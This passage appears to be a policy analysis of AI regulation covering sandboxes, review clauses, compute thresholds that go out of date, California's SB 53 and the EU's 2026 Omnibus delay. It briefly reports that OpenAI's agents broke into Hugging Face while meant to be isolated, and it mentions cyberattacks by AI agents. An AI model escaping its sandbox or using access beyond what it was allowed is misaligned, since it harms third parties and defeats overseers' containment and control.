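The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. The sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies comply with the act, and small firms get priority. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the act during the test, but it remains liable for harm to other people. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether European sandboxes make AI products safer or cheaper to approve.

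Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House science office to exempt it from particular federal regulations for two years. The company could renew the exemption four times, for ten years in total. It would have to describe the risks and how it would limit them. If the agency responsible for a rule missed the deadline to respond, the office could assume the agency agreed.

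If officials did nothing, a company would therefore get its waiver when it applied, and the ordinary rule would return when the waiver ran out. An understaffed agency could grant a waiver by failing to answer, and a company with many products could file more requests than officials had time to study. Requiring written approval would avoid this, though it would let a slow agency block useful tests.

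A frontier developer would gain little from such waivers today, because few federal rules apply to training a model. That would change if Congress passed both bills, since a developer might then ask to be excused from the minimum requirements the Under Secretary wrote under the FRONTIER Act.

Frontier models are also poorly suited to this kind of experiment, because so few companies train them that officials could not usefully compare an exempt group with a regulated one. A sandbox also protects the public only if the harm stays inside it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be working in isolation.

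## Review clauses and rules that can be updated quickly

A law without an expiry date still has to change as the technology does. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is hard for governments. They can easily change a technology's course early on, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government that restricted chatbots in 2020 would have been guessing at their harms. Suspending a leading model in 2030 may disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on it.

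*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. The report describes SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires companies to disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

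In 2011 Gary Marchant, an American law professor, called a related difficulty the pacing problem. Legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at changing them. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, while Marchant's account supports faster ways of changing the rules.

Some parts of a frontier AI law go out of date faster than others. A duty to report the theft of model weights will probably still make sense in ten years, but a compute threshold or a test named in the law may be outdated within three.

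### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated in January that the length of tasks AI agents can complete 50% of the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Two later estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

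| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In three years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | About 5,000-fold | About 87,000-fold |
| Four months | 8-fold | 512-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold | 175-fold |

At the middle rate, agents that can do a one-hour task today would be able to do a 512-hour task in three years, or about three months of full-time work. Old test results become a poor guide to what agents can do as task length grows, although the danger a model poses does not grow in the same proportion.

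Errors in individual measurements matter less than the choice of trend. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, or less than six weeks of growth at a four-month doubling time. A more serious doubt is whether the trend will continue. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, so a slowdown could go unnoticed for a while. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". But even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, task length would still grow eightfold in three years.

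Compute thresholds also become outdated because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (with a range of 5 to 14 months), which is close to tripling efficiency each year.

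| Years later | Halving every 14 months | Threefold gain a year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

In every column, the training compute needed for the capability falls below the American threshold within a year. It falls below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 after about 17 months at the fastest rate and nearly four years at the slowest.

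The threshold covers more models as developers buy more chips. No model had passed 10^26 operations when President Biden's 2023 order introduced the figure, and Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These figures are extrapolations and would be lower if AI investment fell.

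A threshold can therefore cover models that don't need regulating while missing others that do, and the remedy depends on what worries legislators. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the ability is just as dangerous in a model that was cheap to train. The threshold should instead rise as the frontier advances if their concern is the unknown abilities of unusually advanced models.

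*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* finds a precedent for the second approach in US chemicals law, which treats a substance as new until the Environmental Protection Agency adds it to a list. A model could similarly leave the frontier category once officials understood it. But a model they understood might still be dangerous, so they would still need rules for known dangers.

### Who can change the threshold

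| Provision | Who acts | How fast | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 112 | The Commission reports and may propose changes | Yearly for banned and high-risk uses; the whole act by August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council must usually pass a law |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission changes the compute threshold or adds other measures | At any time, plus up to three months for objections, which can be extended to six | Parliament or Council can block the change |
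| SB 53 | California's Department of Technology makes recommendations | Yearly, starting by 1 January 2027 | The legislature must pass a bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Under Secretary raises thresholds by rule | At any time, but a rule takes months or years | Public comment, White House review and the courts |

Article 112 and the SB 53 provision are review clauses, while the other two provisions let officials change the law themselves.

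The timetable on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which gives the text as adopted in 2024, is slow for frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the first full evaluation of the act is due four years later. The Commission must evaluate its AI Office, which supervises those models, by August 2028. But Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold sooner in response to better algorithms or hardware. It does not appear to have done so yet.

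The FRONTIER Act would give officials a narrower power. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to target developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. This would exclude ordinary models as 10^26 operations became cheap. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The Under Secretary could still widen coverage somewhat by defining which later modifications count towards a model's compute total.

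The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold beside it. The power to change a number is of little use if the measure itself stops working, as happened with US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

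### California's scheduled and unscheduled reviews

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report to the legislature. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

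The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public register, listed no report as filed in August 2026, and none appears to have come out since. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June. It lists what the department must take into account:

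- thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where that suits SB 53's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it;
- how simple that is to work out;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three favour training compute over the capability-based definition that Maldonado wants. The department has more freedom over the revenue test, because the statute requires it to make the definition of "large frontier developer" fit well-resourced companies. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales is well resourced, so the department could recommend adding a test based on funds or spending.

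The department will have little official evidence for its first report. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the state's yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers also start in January 2027. The legislature could use all three reports together, but the department cannot rely on the published incident figures until its second report.

A faster review came from outside this process. After cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom convened a four-person expert panel in the autumn of 2026, and his office published its recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown, cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from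 15 days to 48 hours, and letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI. The legislature would have to pass most of this, and could take up new bills from 7 December.

The panel considered the whole system in about two months, while the scheduled review covers three definitions. An incident got politicians' attention more quickly than a review date set by statute. A government that waits for incidents, however, will review its rules only after something has gone visibly wrong.

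### What happens to promised reviews

In Britain, the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 normally requires ministers who make business regulations to include a duty to review them within five years. The review must consider whether the regulation achieved its objectives, whether those objectives still make sense, and whether a less burdensome rule could achieve them. In *Losing Impact* (2022), a House of Lords committee criticised the government's record on these post-implementation reviews, which departments have often completed late or not at all.

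American agencies have a similar record. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for programmes in which the government had committed in advance to reopen a rule and had gathered new evidence for the purpose. They examined 32 US initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five met both conditions. Six of those they excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any of these reviews took place. Other programmes met only one condition. The highway safety agency, for example, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to change a rule.

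McCray and colleagues searched informally, so they may have missed some programmes. They also did not measure whether the five programmes produced better results than ordinary rules. But two of the five offer useful models for frontier AI.

The first is the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for six common air pollutants. Congress told the agency to review each limit every five years. The agency often ran late and began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. It still completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

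Its limit on particles also shows why officials may need to change what they measure. The agency first measured all airborne particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest did the most harm. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the reviews. AI officials would need similar freedom if training compute stopped being a good indicator of danger, and a similar research budget to find out whether it had.

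In aviation, reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation crash and some near misses, then recommends changes. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over aircraft cargo doors that had failed in flight. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them. Frontier AI has no such body, so OpenAI could limit the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

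McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies resist reviewing their rules. Reopening an old rule takes money from new ones and can make an agency look weak, and officials find it hard to enforce a rule that they may soon relax. Companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing, while campaign groups may fear losing to richer opponents if a rule is reopened. In the five successful programmes, pressure for review generally came from outside the agency, and one group assessed the evidence while another decided on the rule.

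SB 53 also makes reporting a statutory duty, which is stronger than an agency's own promise, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

### Technology-neutral wording

Drafters can reduce the need for updates by describing an ability or a harm instead of a technique. Compare two invented duties:

- "Test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release."
- "Test any model that could materially help someone make a biological weapon before release."

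The second duty would still apply if developers replaced today's training methods. But deciding whether it applies requires a judgment about what counts as material help, whereas a developer can calculate whether the first duty applies.

In 1988 the US Congress passed a privacy law to protect records of video rentals, which covered cassettes "or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court let customers sue the streaming service Hulu under that phrase, although streaming did not exist in 1988. Hulu won in 2015 on other grounds. The loose phrase kept the law useful, but Hulu had to go through years of litigation over its obligations to its customers.

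A standard that moves with the most advanced models is more precise than a fixed one. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, so its standard rises as they improve. The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have stayed at the 2024 level, so it would have covered more and more models as that level became ordinary. Lawyers would also have argued over which tests to compare.

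Legislators can combine the two approaches by stating the purpose in neutral terms and letting officials update the number that implements it. Developers then have a number to plan around, and a court can check whether it still serves the purpose.

### Europe's delay of the high-risk duties

The EU's 2026 Omnibus is the first large test of whether a legislature can revise an AI law without abandoning it. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed.

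The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the new dates as an adaptation to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory and assessment systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the same reason and records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

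BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* instead attributes the package to pressure from member states led by Germany and France, which argued that the original timetable and overlapping rules would make it harder for European companies to compete with American and Chinese rivals. The Omnibus also includes permanent concessions that late standards do not explain. For example, companies that provide or use AI once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

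The package contains both reasonable adjustments and signs of a retreat from regulation. Without standards or assessment bodies, many companies could not have shown that they complied, so postponing the duties was a reasonable response to the governments' own delays. The weaker staff-training duty looks more like a concession to business. But legislators also added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which does not fit a general retreat. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and legislators postpone the duties again, the evidence of a retreat will be much stronger.

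The scheduled yearly review played only a small part. It took about a year to publish, which is too slow to keep up with either the technology or the legislature. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted about the list of bans saw no need to change it. They thought it was too early to judge, because the bans had only just begun to apply and nobody was enforcing them yet. The Commission consulted them in May and June 2025, but its report is dated 20 May 2026. By then negotiators had already settled the Omnibus, including the new bans.

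The delay also shows how flexibility conflicts with legal certainty. The Commission had proposed starting the duties on stand-alone systems six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports that legislators chose a fixed timetable instead. Companies can now plan for one date, but people affected by these systems have to wait until then for the duties to apply, even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to amend the act a second time or apply the duties without them.

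Finland insisted during the negotiations that companies needed to know the rules well before August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* notes that companies that had prepared for the original dates may now have to revise their plans. Those that waited saved money, and if deadlines often change this late, more companies will wait. Companies may also expect further changes, because the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the wider digital package as only the first step before a review of the EU's whole digital rulebook.

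### How much power to give an agency

Supporters of letting an agency update a frontier law rely on four claims:

1. Some of the numbers in the law will be badly wrong within about three years.
2. A legislature is too slow or too busy to correct them.
3. An agency can do so faster.
4. It will use the power to serve the law's purpose.

The first is likely for compute thresholds, even at the slower rates of progress. The second and third are less certain. The EU's Omnibus took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it, and New York amended the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. A US agency usually needs several months to several years to take comments and issue a final rule, which then takes effect at least 30 days later. White House review typically adds several months.

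Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also write a shorter procedure into the statute. The stronger argument for an agency is that it can work on the threshold every year, while legislators may return to it only after a scandal.

American courts also limit what Congress can delegate to agencies. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency is more exposed to a lawsuit if it relies on an implied power to define a term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a law that covers models as capable as those of 2024 but does not direct an agency to translate this into a compute figure. Companies could challenge any figure the agency chose. An explicit power is safer, though a power to set only compute figures may not let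 the agency switch to another measure.

A very broad power carries a different risk, which is a legal challenge. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935, and it kept the lenient test in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. But judges also expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, so a vague power to regulate whatever an agency considers frontier AI would be vulnerable.

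The fourth claim depends on who runs the agency and who lobbies it. An official hostile to the law could exempt every developer by raising the threshold to 10^30 operations. Large companies can also afford to take part in every review, while a small campaign group may manage only one. The power in the FRONTIER Act would especially favour companies, since they could ask for a higher threshold each year and nobody could ask for a lower one.

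Congress could reduce these dangers by setting limits, for example by letting the Under Secretary move the compute threshold only between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The Under Secretary would have to publish the evidence for each change, with an assessment from a separate scientific panel. A lower threshold could apply only to training runs that start at least 90 days later, so that no developer would become covered partway through a run planned under the old rule.
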